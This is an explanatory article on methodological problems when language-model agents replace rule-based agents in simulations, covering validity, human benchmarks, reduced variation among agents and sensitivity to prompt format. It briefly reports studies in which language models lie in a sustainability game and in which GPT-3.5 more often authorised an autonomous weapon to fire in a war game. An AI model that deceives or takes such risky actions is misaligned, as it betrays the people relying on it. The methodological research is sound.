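# Validity problems when language-model agents replace rule-based agents in simulations

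## Rule-based agents, language-model agents and what a simulation can show

An agent-based model is a computer simulation in which many agents act and interact while a researcher observes the overall outcome. The agents may represent drivers, households, companies or animals. Each has its own state, such as a position or a bank balance, and its own way of deciding what to do next. The outcome arises from the agents' behavior and isn't coded directly. For example, a traffic jam in a simulated city forms because of how the simulated drivers brake and follow one another.

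For most of the method's history, simulations used rule-based agents, whose every decision follows from a rule in the program's code, possibly with some random draws. Since 2023 many researchers have replaced the rule with a call to a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. A language-model agent receives a prompt describing its role and situation, and the text the model writes back is its decision. Researchers now use these agents to simulate AI companies, regulators and AI systems themselves, sometimes to test whether a proposed safety failure could arise at all. Language-model agents can read news, bargain and change their plans, but using them in place of rule-based agents also changes what a simulation is evidence of.

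The idea of agent-based models dates from the 1940s, when the mathematician John von Neumann described a machine that could copy itself and his colleague Stanislaw Ulam suggested laying it out as cells on a grid. The best-known early model of a society is Thomas Schelling's, published in 1971 and worked out with coins and graph paper. Two kinds of residents occupy a board, and a resident moves when too few neighbours are of its own kind. The residents can end up in separate blocks even if each wants only about 30% of its neighbours to be like it. The model showed that sharp segregation can arise without strong prejudice, which many people had assumed was necessary, but it did not show what had caused segregation in any real city. Agent-based models spread in the 1990s, and researchers have since applied them to epidemics, stock markets, traffic and the settlement history of the ancient Anasazi.

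Epstein (2006), in *Agent-Based Computational Models and Generative Social Science*, sets out the standard experiment. The researcher puts a varied population of agents into a space with nobody in charge, lets them interact with their neighbours by simple rules and on limited information, and sees whether the large-scale pattern of interest appears.

### Two labs and one budget

The following example is invented and serves only as an illustration. Two AI labs each have one unit of budget per round. Each lab splits its unit between safety, *s*, and speed, 1 − *s*, and the spending on speed adds to the lab's capability. The leading lab always keeps *s* = 0.3. The lagging lab looks at the gap between the leader's capability and its own, and sets

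*s* = max(0, 0.3 − 0.1 × gap).

The leader starts with a capability of 3 and the lagging lab with 2, so the gap is 1. In the first round, the lagging lab spends 0.2 on safety and 0.8 on speed. The leader moves to 3.7 and the lagging lab to 2.8, so the gap falls to 0.9. In the second round, the lagging lab spends 0.21 on safety and 0.79 on speed. The leader moves to 4.4 and the lagging lab to 3.59, so the gap falls to 0.81.

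The rule is enough to work out the third round and all later ones. Each round, the leader gains 0.7 and the lagging lab gains 0.7 plus a tenth of the gap, so the gap shrinks by 10%. The cut in safety spending is a tenth of the gap, so it shrinks at the same rate. The lagging lab's safety spending goes from 0.2 to 0.21 to 0.219 and climbs back towards 0.3. The cuts (0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and so on) add up to 1, the size of the starting gap, because the lagging lab catches up only by moving spending out of safety.

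Rule-based agents make it easy to test a suspected cause, because a modeller can remove it and leave everything else unchanged. Raising the lagging lab's reaction from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles its first safety cut and closes the gap by 20% a round, but the cuts still add up to 1. In this model, how strongly the lab reacts affects when it cuts safety but not how much it cuts in total. If the reaction goes back to 0.1 and the leader matches the lagging lab's safety spending, both labs spend 0.2 and gain 0.8, so the gap stays at 1 and safety never recovers. Only one line differs from the original model, so the recovery there must have depended on the leader not responding.

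Most real models also contain chance. If each lab's progress included a random bonus, one run (a complete execution of the simulation) would differ from the next. The modeller could still repeat any run exactly by reusing its seed, the number that fixes the program's random draws. Because a computer produces its "random" numbers by a fixed procedure, Epstein concludes that every seeded run is a strict logical deduction and that a batch of runs with different seeds is a distribution of theorems. The premises are the lines of code, which anybody can read.

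### Showing that something can happen and predicting that it will

The two-lab model shows that if a lab cuts safety spending in proportion to its lag, that spending can dip and then recover on its own, provided the leader does not react. It does not show that any actual lab behaves this way, and the figure 0.1 is not based on evidence.

Epstein's motto for the field is "If you didn't grow it, you didn't explain its emergence." But a set of rules that grows the right pattern is only a candidate explanation, and possibly a bad one. Epstein's example is a mathematical procedure that draws a very convincing fern, but not in the way a plant grows. It draws the tip first, then a few outer branches, then a chunk of root. When two sets of rules produce the same pattern equally well, the modeller has to find out how individuals really behave, perhaps through experiments in a psychology laboratory.

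A simulation can show that a mechanism is able to produce an outcome, as Schelling's board did, or it can predict what real people, institutions or AI systems will do. Prediction requires more of the modeller, who would have to estimate the lagging lab's reaction from real budgets, forecast budgets that nobody has seen yet, and be right more than once.

How far explanation can be separated from prediction is disputed. Epstein (2008), in *Why Model?*, lists sixteen reasons other than prediction for building a model, starting with explanation, and notes that plate tectonics explains earthquakes without predicting when the next one will occur. *Contra Epstein, Good Explanations Predict* (2009), a reply in the same journal, objected that this plays down prediction, contrary to centuries of scientific practice, and attributed his view to a mistaken fear that agent-based models need defending against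 the charge that they do not forecast. The objection is strong against claims that a simulation explains why something actually happened, since such claims should have testable consequences. It is much weaker against claims that something is merely possible, since Schelling's counterexample, for instance, would stand even if the model had never forecast anything.

A simulation result that shows a possible mechanism can be mistaken for a prediction. In 1972 a group working for the Club of Rome published a model of world population and resources, built from equations without individual agents, and described its graphs as indications of tendencies. Many readers took the graphs for forecasts, and critics attacked them as such. Simulations of AI labs can be misread in the same way. For example, readers may take a result showing how a race could erode safety spending as a prediction that it will.

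### Replacing the rule with a language model

Rule-based agents are easy to inspect, but their behavior is simplistic. *Large Language Models Empowered Agent-based Modeling and Simulation*, an early survey by Gao, Lan and colleagues (2023), gave this as a main reason for using language models instead. Rules capture only some of the ways people differ, and their many parameters are hard to set from data. Gao, Lan and colleagues argued that a language model can take on a character from a description and act without predefined instructions. The evidence on whether this makes simulations more accurate is mixed.

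Suppose the modeller replaces the lagging lab's rule with a language model that is told it is the lab's strategy team. The leader keeps its fixed 0.3, and ordinary code still adds up the capabilities. This is a hybrid simulation, in which language models make some decisions and written rules determine the rest.

In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated six fictional AI companies over 40 monthly rounds, along with a regulator, funders, a media outlet and 51 consumer segments. Language models played the companies' strategy teams, the regulator and the funders. Each month, every strategy team divided its budget among research and development, safety, and product. Written rules governed the media, the consumers, the scoring of AI systems and the growth of capability.

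The lagging lab's decision now takes several steps. The old rule used only the number 1, but a language model works on text, so the program first has to put the lab's state into a message. "Your capability is 2 and your rival's is 3", "you trail the leader by one point" and "you have a third less capability than the leader" all report the same state. The modeller chooses the wording but does not specify how a word like "trail" will affect the model's output. What the message omits also matters. In the rule-based version of Dave and colleagues' simulation, a company's planning rule reacts directly when the regulator targets that company. In the language-model version, the monthly message has no section on regulatory interventions, so information about them reaches the model only through their effects.

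The program adds a persona, the part of the prompt that tells the model whom or what to play, and usually some memory to the state. A persona such as "You are the strategy team at an AI lab" brings in whatever the model learned in training about strategy teams and AI labs. Dave and colleagues gave their companies invented names so that the model could not draw on a real firm's reputation, but the descriptions still follow the public positioning of real firms. One company, Apex AI, builds frontier systems on the theory that safety problems emerge at scale, and the researchers match it to Anthropic when they compare results with outside data. A model trained on a lot of text about the industry may well make the same match unprompted. For memory, each strategy team writes a memo of a sentence or two for its future self. The program puts the last two months' memos into the next prompt, so part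 of the agent's situation is now text that no human wrote.

The model then generates its answer piece by piece, choosing each piece according to probabilities that depend on the prompt and on billions of numbers fixed in training. The decision happens in this step, none of which the modeller wrote. If the modeller puts the old rule into words, such as "when you fall behind, cut safety spending a little", the size of the cut still depends on the model. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) notes that the agent interprets such a sentence, and that a test with a single sentence measures the effect of that wording under the model's own prior inclinations.

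The program next has to convert the answer into a number, because it cannot calculate with "we should trim safety modestly to regain momentum". The usual solution is to require a fixed format. Dave and colleagues asked for one of five signals per budget item, from "much_more" to "much_less", relative to the current level. A company can therefore choose "less" but not an exact figure such as 0.21, so the conversion code sets the amount. If an answer did not fit the format, the program repeated the request, up to three attempts in all, after which the company kept its previous budget. In the main language-model runs, fewer than 2% of calls per run ended that way, and the researchers excluded any run with a higher rate and queued it to be rerun. The fallback is sensible, but it means that a written rule sometimes sets the budget instead of the language model. The format also puts the decision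 before the reasoning, so that the decision is not lost if the answer runs long, which means the stated reasons come after the choice they are supposed to explain.

Last, the code updates the world. In the two-lab model this is the same addition as before, but the modeller may need new safeguards, such as a limit in case the language model returns a spend of 1.4 units out of 1. In both versions, Dave and colleagues apply the average of a company's last three budget choices to represent the delay between a decision and its execution, so a sudden change at first has only a third of its full effect. The next message describes the updated world, which depends partly on the last answer, so anything unintended that entered in one round carries over into the next.

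In the rule-based version by Dave and colleagues, a critical incident, such as a serious security breach, makes a company move 0.12 of its budget from research to safety, and then a further 0.048 in the following round. A company that has lost more than two percentage points of market share over three rounds moves 0.03 from research to product. None of the four planning rules takes money out of safety, so a rule-based company cannot reproduce the behaviour in the two-lab example, which is cutting the safety budget to catch up. The language model can make that cut in any month by writing "less", and can do so for reasons that appear nowhere in the code.

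A language model is also a program, so running one on a fixed machine with all its random draws fixed would still be a deduction in Epstein's sense. But the premises would include the model's billions of trained parameters, which nobody can read the way they would read a rule.

### Three questions to ask of the same curve

The language-model version might produce the same result as the rule, with safety spending dropping to 0.2 in the first round and then slowly rising as the gap closes. A reader might conclude from the similar curves that the two simulations support each other.

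A study has internal validity if the mechanism it names, and not something else in the set-up, caused the outcome. This is easy to establish in the rule-based version, because the lagging lab responds only to the gap. In the language-model version, the model may also have reacted to the word "trail", to an idea of how a hungry start-up behaves, or to a memo from the previous round promising to "restore safety investment soon". One check is to tell the same model that the gap is zero and see whether it still cuts safety investment. Researchers can still change one line and rerun the simulation, but that line is now a sentence, and changing it can alter several influences on the model at once.

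*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) describes simulations in which agents appeared to settle on shared conventions without negotiating. Some of this apparent agreement arose because every agent saw the same list of names in the same order. When each agent saw the list in a different order, coordination took 1.5 to 2.5 times as long in seven of eight models and became unreliable in the eighth.

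External validity is whether a result carries over from the simulation to the world. The rule-based version does badly on this because nobody measured the 0.1. The language model's answers may sound far more like a real strategy team's, but that is weak evidence of external validity, as the fern example suggests. A simulation can have one kind of validity without the other. The two-lab rule is transparent, but we learn almost nothing about real labs from it. A language-model simulation could in principle track real budgets closely without anyone being able to identify why.

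A simulation is repeatable in the strict sense if the same set-up always produces an identical run, and in a looser sense if it produces the same distribution of outcomes over many runs. A rule-based model with a recorded seed is repeatable in both senses. Simulations that use language models on a company's servers are usually not repeatable in the strict sense. Dave and colleagues reuse seeds so that paired runs share the simulation's own random draws, but the seeds do not control the sampling on the server, and responses are not perfectly deterministic even with the model's randomness setting at zero. Losing strict repeatability may be tolerable if the distribution of outcomes stays the same, but if the distribution shifts too, later researchers cannot check the finding.

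A claim that a mechanism can produce an outcome depends mainly on internal validity, whereas a prediction requires external validity. Dave and colleagues use their simulation to generate hypotheses and say that it does not predict any real market. They require it to be right only about the direction of each effect and the ranking of the conditions they compared, not about the size of the effects.

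### Person, institution or AI system

External validity also depends on what the agent represents, its referent. In much of the early work, language models played people. People are at least available for comparison, because they have answered surveys and taken part in experiments, and a researcher can give the same choice to a human sample and to a thousand simulated respondents. In this line of work, *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* treats populations of language-model agents as instruments of social science and sets out to calibrate them against human behaviour.

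Institutions are harder to simulate. In reality, board meetings, investor calls, staff departures and legal advice would all shape the lagging lab's budget, but the simulation reduces them to one agent's response to a prompt. There are only a handful of leading AI labs, they keep most of their budget decisions private, and nobody can rerun the industry's history. Dave and colleagues, whose language-model agents all represent organisations, accept that they have no real alternative ecosystem to test against. They use written rules for consumers, the only large human population in their simulation.

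A language model that plays a consumer in a simulation is a tool for studying something else, but one that plays an AI system is also an example of what is being studied. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) uses language models in this second way, testing whether they lie in a game about sustainability. It also runs rule-based agents in the same environment, with explicit preferences for producing and attacking. Their behaviour traces directly to known settings, so they provide a transparent comparison, though they are not meant to imitate a language model's reasoning.

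Simulations that study language models themselves, rather than using them as stand-ins for people, can show what an AI system is capable of doing without instruction. If a language model lies without being told to, then at least one real AI system can lie in at least one setting, and a single well-documented run may be enough to show that. A rule-based agent that lies can't provide this evidence, because it lies only if a programmer wrote a rule that makes it lie. The purpose of the simulation also affects how to interpret a decision that changes with the wording of the prompt. The change is measurement error if the model stands in for a person, but it may be a finding if the model itself is being studied, because deployed AI systems also act on prompts whose wording could have been different.

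The advantage is limited, because a specimen represents only one version of one model, and its successor may behave differently. A persona can also turn the specimen back into an actor, even when the code that adds up the two labs' capabilities stays the same. If the prompt for the lagging lab reads "you are the strategy team", the model represents an institution, and whether real strategy teams act that way remains open. If the lab in the story has handed its budget to an AI agent, and the prompt gives the model that job as itself, then a cut in safety spending is a real AI system's decision in a toy setting. If the prompt casts the model as a scheming superintelligence of the 2040s, the model is playing a part again, and no such system exists to compare it with.

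## How much realism language-model agents add

In the two-lab model, the lagging lab can respond to being behind only by moving money out of safety. A real lab that falls behind might also poach engineers, lobby for a licensing law, release a product early or propose that both labs slow down. To include any of these in a rule-based simulation, the modeller has to think of it and write a rule for when it happens. A language-model agent can read an incident report, draft an offer to the other lab, turn down the counter-offer and try something the modeller did not anticipate, as long as the rest of the simulation can process it.

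Using a language model also spares the modeller from inventing a rule that may be wrong. Larooij and Törnberg (2025) recount in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* that critics of older agent-based models complained that modellers often assumed rules that made sense to them, without a clear link to data or theory. The 0.1 in the two-lab model is a guess of this kind, and being easy to read doesn't make it correct. A language model has at least learned from an enormous amount of text by and about people making decisions, so its choices reflect some evidence, even if nobody can tell which.

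Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, give the best-known defence of using language models in place of human research subjects. They think researchers can already use the method, cautiously, for pilot and exploratory studies, and they expect wider uses later, including studies that nobody could run on people, such as tests of large-scale government policy. They rest the case on three results:

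- Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4 predict the effects measured in 70 survey experiments. It scored 91% on an adjusted measure of correlation, and laypeople scored 84%.
- Binz and colleagues trained a language model on data from 160 psychology experiments, and it outperformed existing cognitive models.
- Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 people and gave each transcript to a language model. The resulting agents predicted their subjects' survey answers 85% as well as the subjects' own answers from two weeks earlier did.

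These results are impressive, but none comes from a society of interacting agents. In the first study, Hewitt and colleagues asked the model to predict how people would respond to various messages, without role-playing any of them. The model therefore forecast average responses, whereas an agent in a simulation has to act as one participant and react to the others. Anthis and colleagues add that the study did not report how well GPT-4 did on the results that humans found hard to predict, which would matter most for scientific discovery. They also list five unsolved problems, which they consider tractable: the models' answers vary too little, misrepresent some groups, are too skewed toward pleasing the user, can be right for non-human reasons, and may be wrong in unfamiliar settings.

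### Believability as a test

Larooij and Törnberg reviewed the kind of simulation that those three results don't cover. They searched a research database in March 2025, followed up references, and kept 35 papers that used several interacting language-model agents to try to reproduce human social behaviour. They recorded how each paper checked its simulation.

Fifteen of the 35 papers relied solely on subjective assessments, and 22 used them as their main check. In some papers, researchers or paid crowd workers judged whether the agents seemed believable. In others, the authors argued that a result resembled a familiar social pattern, such as an echo chamber. Some asked a language model to rate the output, which is close to using the simulation to check itself. One person classified all the papers, so a second reader might classify a few differently, but probably not enough to change the overall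 pattern.

About half the papers included some objective comparison with outside evidence, which Larooij and Törnberg count as progress over older agent-based models. But the comparison often didn't test what the simulation was meant to explain. If a model is supposed to show how a recommendation algorithm changes what people share, it doesn't help much to know that the simulated posts read like real ones. Larooij and Törnberg conclude that these simulations have neither the simplicity of abstract models nor the empirical support of data-driven ones, and so appear to contribute neither theory nor findings. That conclusion is harsher than the counts support, because a simulation that nobody has validated properly may still be right. The suggestion that such simulations are most useful for early-stage theorising is easier to accept.

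Believability is an especially weak test for language models because they are best at producing plausible text. Lay readers struggle to tell AI-written text from human text. In *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026) describe the "fluency fallacy" as the mistake of accepting an agent's decision because its explanation reads well. A simulated lab could write "we must protect our customers' trust" to explain raising safety spending one month and cutting it in another.

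As one remedy, Taillandier and colleagues propose hiding the text and showing evaluators only what the agents did, such as the money they moved or the votes they cast. They also suggest a way to measure the problem. Evaluators would rate the plausibility of many decisions, some of which break the simulation's own rules, and researchers would calculate how well the ratings separate valid decisions from invalid ones. If the ratings do no better than chance, believability is not evidence of validity in that simulation. They report no measurements.

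### Matching what individual people decide

Comparing agents with real people is a better test, but the result depends on how accuracy is scored. Suppose five people answer a question on a scale from 1 to 7, and their answers are 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4. A program that predicts 3 for everybody is off by 0.4 points on average. Since the scale is six points wide, that gives an accuracy of 93%, even though the program uses no information about any of the five.

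In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test so far of language models that imitate specific individuals. They gave a model each participant's answers to more than 500 earlier questions, covering demographics, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. The participants and their "digital twins" then took part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. The twins' accuracy was 0.748, barely above the 0.746 of a model given only demographic facts. The twins' model scored 0.734 when given no personal information, and random answers scored 0.629.

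Correlation is more revealing here because it shows whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that also did. The average correlation was about 0.20 with the full information, 0.15 with demographics and 0.08 with no information. The full information therefore helped the model rank people, but not by much. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and neither beat GPT-4.1 overall.

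To reconcile this result with the 85% from the interview study, Peng and colleagues point out that the earlier study calculated correlations across questions for each person, while they calculated theirs across people for each question. A model can do well on the first measure by predicting which questions most people answer with a high number.

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, tested this explanation on four public datasets. They split each answer into the average human answer to that question and the person's deviation from it. Predicting the average for everyone beat the language model in all four datasets, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. The comparison is a little unfair to the model, since the average comes from human answers to the same question, but it still shows that the model adds little about the individual.

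In one of the datasets, the same people had answered the same questions twice, typically about four weeks apart. About 61% of the variance in deviations was stable, so the deviations were not mostly noise. The language model accounted for about 5% of the variance, or roughly 9% of what any model could have predicted. Most of the stable part was specific to particular questions rather than a general tendency to answer high or low, and personas helped least with this question-specific part. Ahn and colleagues give the example of a person who likes jazz but dislikes cilantro, tastes that a general description of the person would rarely reveal.

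Language models seem to predict people's behaviour better from records of past behaviour than from descriptions. In *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs*, Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026) had small open models predict how real users would reply to a post or news article. The models did better when shown up to 29 of a user's earlier replies than when given a written biography inferred from those replies. Predictions can also become more plausible while becoming less accurate. After further training on comments in Luxembourgish, the models' predicted comments were closer to real ones in length but further away in meaning.

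Although the agents in an agent-based model don't usually need to match particular individuals, as the coins in Schelling's model didn't, they do need to respond to their circumstances roughly as their real counterparts would. A correct overall average doesn't guarantee this. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that a simulator can get the overall mix of interested and hesitant customers right while making the eventual buyers too hesitant and the non-buyers too keen. Similarly, simulated labs could cut safety by the right amount on average while the wrong labs make the cuts. A regulation aimed at laggards would then have the wrong effect in the simulation.

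Even at the group level, language models match human answers only modestly. *SimBench* (2025) compared the answers of 45 models with the distribution of human answers across many tasks and populations. The best model came about 40% closer to the human distribution than a guess that gives every option the same probability. Ten models did worse than that guess.

### Matching what groups do

Agents that imitate individuals poorly could still produce the right collective outcome, because their errors may cancel out. Agents that start out realistic could also become less so as they react to each other. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* tests these possibilities with SILICA, a set of five environments in which groups of agents play games that experimenters have already run with people. The tests cover twelve open-weight models, whose trained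 parameters anyone can download, and 9,115 runs.

In one of the games, a public goods game, four players each receive 20 points a round for ten rounds and decide how much to put into a common pool. Each point in the pool returns 0.4 points to every player, so contributing one point gives the group 1.6 points but leaves the contributor 0.6 points worse off. People typically start by contributing about half of their points and contribute less as the game goes on. The study uses 15% as its human benchmark for the last round.

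Eight of the eleven models with enough data gave amounts within ten percentage points of the human figure in the first round, but none did in the last. Seven models gave more in the last round than in the first, three gave exactly the same, and one gave less. Contributions from a rule-based agent that contributes when others do fell from 48% to 7%, much as people's contributions do.

A short written rule reproduced a pattern that ten of eleven language models missed, because the rule was based on research into how people play this game. Another rule-based agent, which learns from its own past payoffs, showed a decline of only three percentage points. Written rules are therefore not more realistic than language models by default.

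In another version of the same game, players can pay to fine each other. This option raises contributions in human experiments, but among the language models it lowered them significantly in four of the nine cases that allowed a comparison. Contributions tended to fall most among the models that spent the most on fines. In those four cases, the simulation got the direction of a sanction's effect wrong, not just its size, which is worrying for anyone who wants to simulate regulators.

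All twelve models were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, so the results don't establish how frontier models would behave. The human benchmarks come mostly from university participants in Europe, North America and Israel. On SILICA's own three-step scale, most findings reached only the lowest level, "exploratory". Some evidence of exaggerated group effects also comes from a simulation of Reddit described by Larooij and Törnberg, in which early likes and dislikes swayed later reactions more strongly than they do among people.

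Even a good match with human results would not prove that the agents are realistic. *LLM Social-Simulation Agents in the Wild Cannot Serve as Social Scientific Evidence* accepts that GPT-4 predicts many experimental effects well, but argues that agents can reach the right outcome through the wrong process, such as recalling a published result.

### The average persona and missing variation

Language models often give answers that are too similar to one another. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) describes this as a tendency to act as an "average persona". Anthis and colleagues attribute it to both initial training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text, and later training on what users prefer. They cite a game in which each player asks for between 11 and 20 points, receives that amount, and gets 20 more for asking for exactly one point less than the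 opponent. Humans' choices varied widely, with a median of 17, while the language models almost always chose 19 or 20.

Digital twins also vary too little, despite their detailed personal records. In Peng and colleagues' study, the twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of 164 outcomes. Ahn and colleagues found that the typical spread of the models' predictions was 63%, 58% and 49% of the human spread in three datasets, but 99% in the fourth, a political survey. Variation also depends on the model. *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026) simulated mental health patients with four models. With two of them, the patients varied about half as much as the real population, and with the other two, they varied slightly more than the real population.

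Losing variation does little harm if only the average matters, but it can do great harm if the outcome depends on unusual agents, such as the first person to panic or the one company willing to take a reckless risk. If risk tolerance follows a bell curve, about 228 people in a population of 10,000 will be more than two standard deviations above the average. A simulation of the same size with the right average but only 60% of the real spread will have about 4 agents above that same level.

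Interaction between agents can magnify the effect of lost variation. In an invented example, each of ten labs cuts its safety budget once enough other labs have done so. The first lab needs no others, the second needs one, the third needs two, and so on up to nine. The first lab's cut therefore triggers the second's, and so on until all ten have cut. If every lab's threshold moves halfway towards the average of 4.5, the average stays the same, but the first lab now waits for more than two others, so no lab cuts. Less variation can also make a simulation more volatile, since agents that all react alike can all panic together.

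Low variation in the agents' answers can make an experiment's effect look larger, because researchers often calculate effect size by dividing the difference between two groups by the standard deviation of the answers. A half-point difference gives an effect size of 0.5 if the standard deviation is one point, but 2 if it is a quarter of a point.

More capable models do not necessarily make simulations more realistic. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) compared simulated and human results on 15 studies held back from training. The average error in effect size was about 0.8 for an unadapted open model and between 1.3 and 3.9 for three frontier models. In one study, all three frontier models gave answers that did not vary within each experimental condition. A model the researchers trained for the purpose stayed closer to the human distributions, so the average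 persona is probably not inherent to language models.

Asking for more varied characters is less reliable. Taillandier and colleagues review evidence that stronger prompts can turn distinct personas into caricatures, and that safety training makes models suppress hostile behaviour in particular. Agents that start out varied may also grow alike during a run. Taillandier and colleagues propose tracking this with an index equal to one minus the ratio of the current variance to the initial variance. If the variance of the agents' opinions falls from 4 to 1, the index is 0.75, meaning three quarters of the original variance is gone.

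Further training on human answers can restore the spread of answers without giving the unusual answers to the right agents. In one of Ahn and colleagues' datasets, it raised the spread from 63% to 93% of the human level, but the model became worse at predicting how particular people would answer particular questions. That may be good enough for simulating a crowd of anonymous consumers, but in a simulation of six AI companies, it matters a great deal whether the reckless company is the leader or the smallest.

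### Realism when there is no record

All these tests need human data, and comparable data rarely exist for institutions. One of the closest attempts is a war game in *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024). In it, 107 national security experts, in 21 teams, advised the US president in a fictional crisis with China near Taiwan. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 played the same game, with one model writing the whole discussion of a six-person team and then the team's decisions. The researchers simulated 80 games for each set-up.

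Players could choose from 21 actions across two moves. A statistical test found no significant difference between how often GPT-3.5 and the experts chose 13 of these actions. For GPT-4, the number was 8. These results don't show that the frequencies were the same, especially with only 21 human teams. On the other actions, the models differed from the experts and from each other. For instance, GPT-3.5 more often allowed an AI weapon to fire automatically.

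The discussions were less lifelike than the totals. Simulated players rarely disagreed, even when the prompt required them to discuss their options, and Lamparth and colleagues call this a "farcical harmony". Making the players pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to their decisions. Both models are now long out of date, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. But the experts were also playing a role, a limitation that better models won't remove. Even a perfect match would have shown only that a language model plays the National Security Council as experts play it, and the real council might act differently.

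Simulated AI labs are even harder to validate, because no large group of experts has played the labs under the same conditions as the models. A modeller can instead check parts of the simulation, as Anthis and colleagues suggest for studies that are impossible with human subjects. For example, security managers could rank the same incident reports as the simulated labs, and experienced negotiators could bargain over the same agreement. These checks would catch some gross errors, but they would not show that the parts behave realistically once they interact, and the public goods game is a reason to doubt that they do.

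An agent that stands in for a future AI system can't be compared with the real system, which doesn't exist yet. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026) notes that departures from human behaviour are informative when AI behaviour is the subject, but this doesn't help when today's model plays a much more capable successor. Larooij and Törnberg warn that language models can become erratic in situations with little precedent, which are the ones safety researchers want to explore.

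A modeller can still make the situation realistic by giving the simulated system the information, powers and incentives that such a system would plausibly have. The simulated system's behaviour is then a hypothesis about what a real one would do. If readers find that behaviour realistic, it fits their expectations of advanced AI, which may come from the same books and articles that the model was trained on.

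## Prompt wording and format as hidden parameters

A modeller who doubts the 0.1 in the two-lab model can try every value from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, which takes 21 simulations, and plot how the dip in safety spending depends on it. The outcome changes gradually, so 0.12 is unlikely to give a surprising result if 0.10 and 0.15 did not.

In the language-model version, the sentence that reports the capability gap partly determines how much an agent cuts safety, as a parameter does in the rule-based version. "You trail the leader by one point" might produce a larger cut than "your capability is 2 and your rival's is 3". The modeller can test both sentences, but there is no sentence halfway between them and no complete list of alternatives. The order of the instructions, the labels, the line breaks and the choice between a paragraph and a list present the same problem. Ten such choices with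 three options each give 59,049 different prompts. Each choice is a parameter because it can affect the outcome, but it has no name or numerical value, and modellers often make it without recognising it as an assumption.

*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which models' scores on test questions changed with separators, capitalization, spacing and paraphrasing. In one study of 20 models and 39 tasks, paraphrasing changed how the models ranked. In another, Llama-2-70B-chat, an older open model, scored 45 points higher with the best prompt than with the worst.

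Newer models are steadier on such questions, but changes to the prompt can still lower their scores. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) made changes that left the correct answer the same, such as typos, extra spaces and paraphrases. Across six multiple-choice tests, the worst losses from each of four kinds of change averaged 2.6 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.1 for GPT-5.

Simulations can be far more sensitive to prompt wording than benchmarks are, probably for two reasons. First, a good model can reach the right answer to a test question from many wordings, but there is no right answer for a lab's budget or a player's next move. Second, a benchmark averages over thousands of different questions, so a wording that hurts on one may help on another, whereas a simulation gives the model the same persona in every round of every run.

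### Changing the wording and changing the design

Rule-based agents do not have this problem. The lagging lab's rule, 0.3 − 0.1 × gap, could be written as (3 − gap) ÷ 10, and every run would come out the same.

*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of change to simulations with language-model agents. A representation-level change alters the wording or format of a situation but not its content, such as when a modeller rewrites a persona paragraph as a list. A design-level change alters the simulated situation itself, such as the network, the payoffs or the model used.

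If a simulated lab cuts safety more when it is two points behind than when it is one point behind, that may be a finding about how the gap matters, because real labs also trail by different amounts. If the outcome also changes when the researcher describes the same situation in a list instead of a paragraph, at least part of it comes from the prompt, because that choice corresponds to nothing about a real lab. Sensitivity to the prompt's wording or format is therefore a sign of an artefact by itself, while sensitivity to the simulation's design, such as the size of the gap, could be an artefact or a result.

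It is sometimes hard to separate wording effects that are artifacts of the model from those that belong in the simulation, because people react to wording too. Simulated voters, for example, should respond to how a ballot question is phrased. The argument also applies only when the model stands in for somebody else, not when the model itself is being studied.

### One persona in three formats

Ye and colleagues' main experiment, reported in May 2026, is a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In each round, both players get 3 points if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting scores more in any single round, whatever the other player does. But over ten rounds, two players who always cooperate get 30 points each, while two who always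 defect get only 10.

The same model played both sides, and both copies received the same persona, a strategic player who wants to maximise its long-term payoff. The researchers varied only the format, which was a short paragraph, a bulleted list or a table with labelled rows, and ran each version 30 times.

With GPT-5.2, agents given the list cooperated 76 percentage points less often than agents given the paragraph. The gap was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

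In October the same team published fuller results in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026). GPT-5.2's cooperation rate was 98.2% with the paragraph and 23.0% with the list. The 75.2-point difference has a 95% confidence interval from 62 to 88, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The figures below show the change in each model's cooperation rate, in percentage points, when the list or the table replaced the paragraph.

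| Model | List | Table |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −75.2 | −1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −77.7 | −14.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −35.7 | −36.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | −1.3 | −7.7 |

GPT-5.2 agents cooperated almost without exception when given the persona as a paragraph, but mostly defected when given it as bullet points. A researcher who tried only one format would have been confident in the result after thirty runs.

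There is also no simple correction. The table has a similar effect to the paragraph on GPT-5.2 and to the list on Gemini. DeepSeek seemed unaffected by the choice between paragraph and list, but the table lowered its result by 7.7 points. All four models now have stronger successors, and the effect varies too much among these four to infer its size in a newer model.

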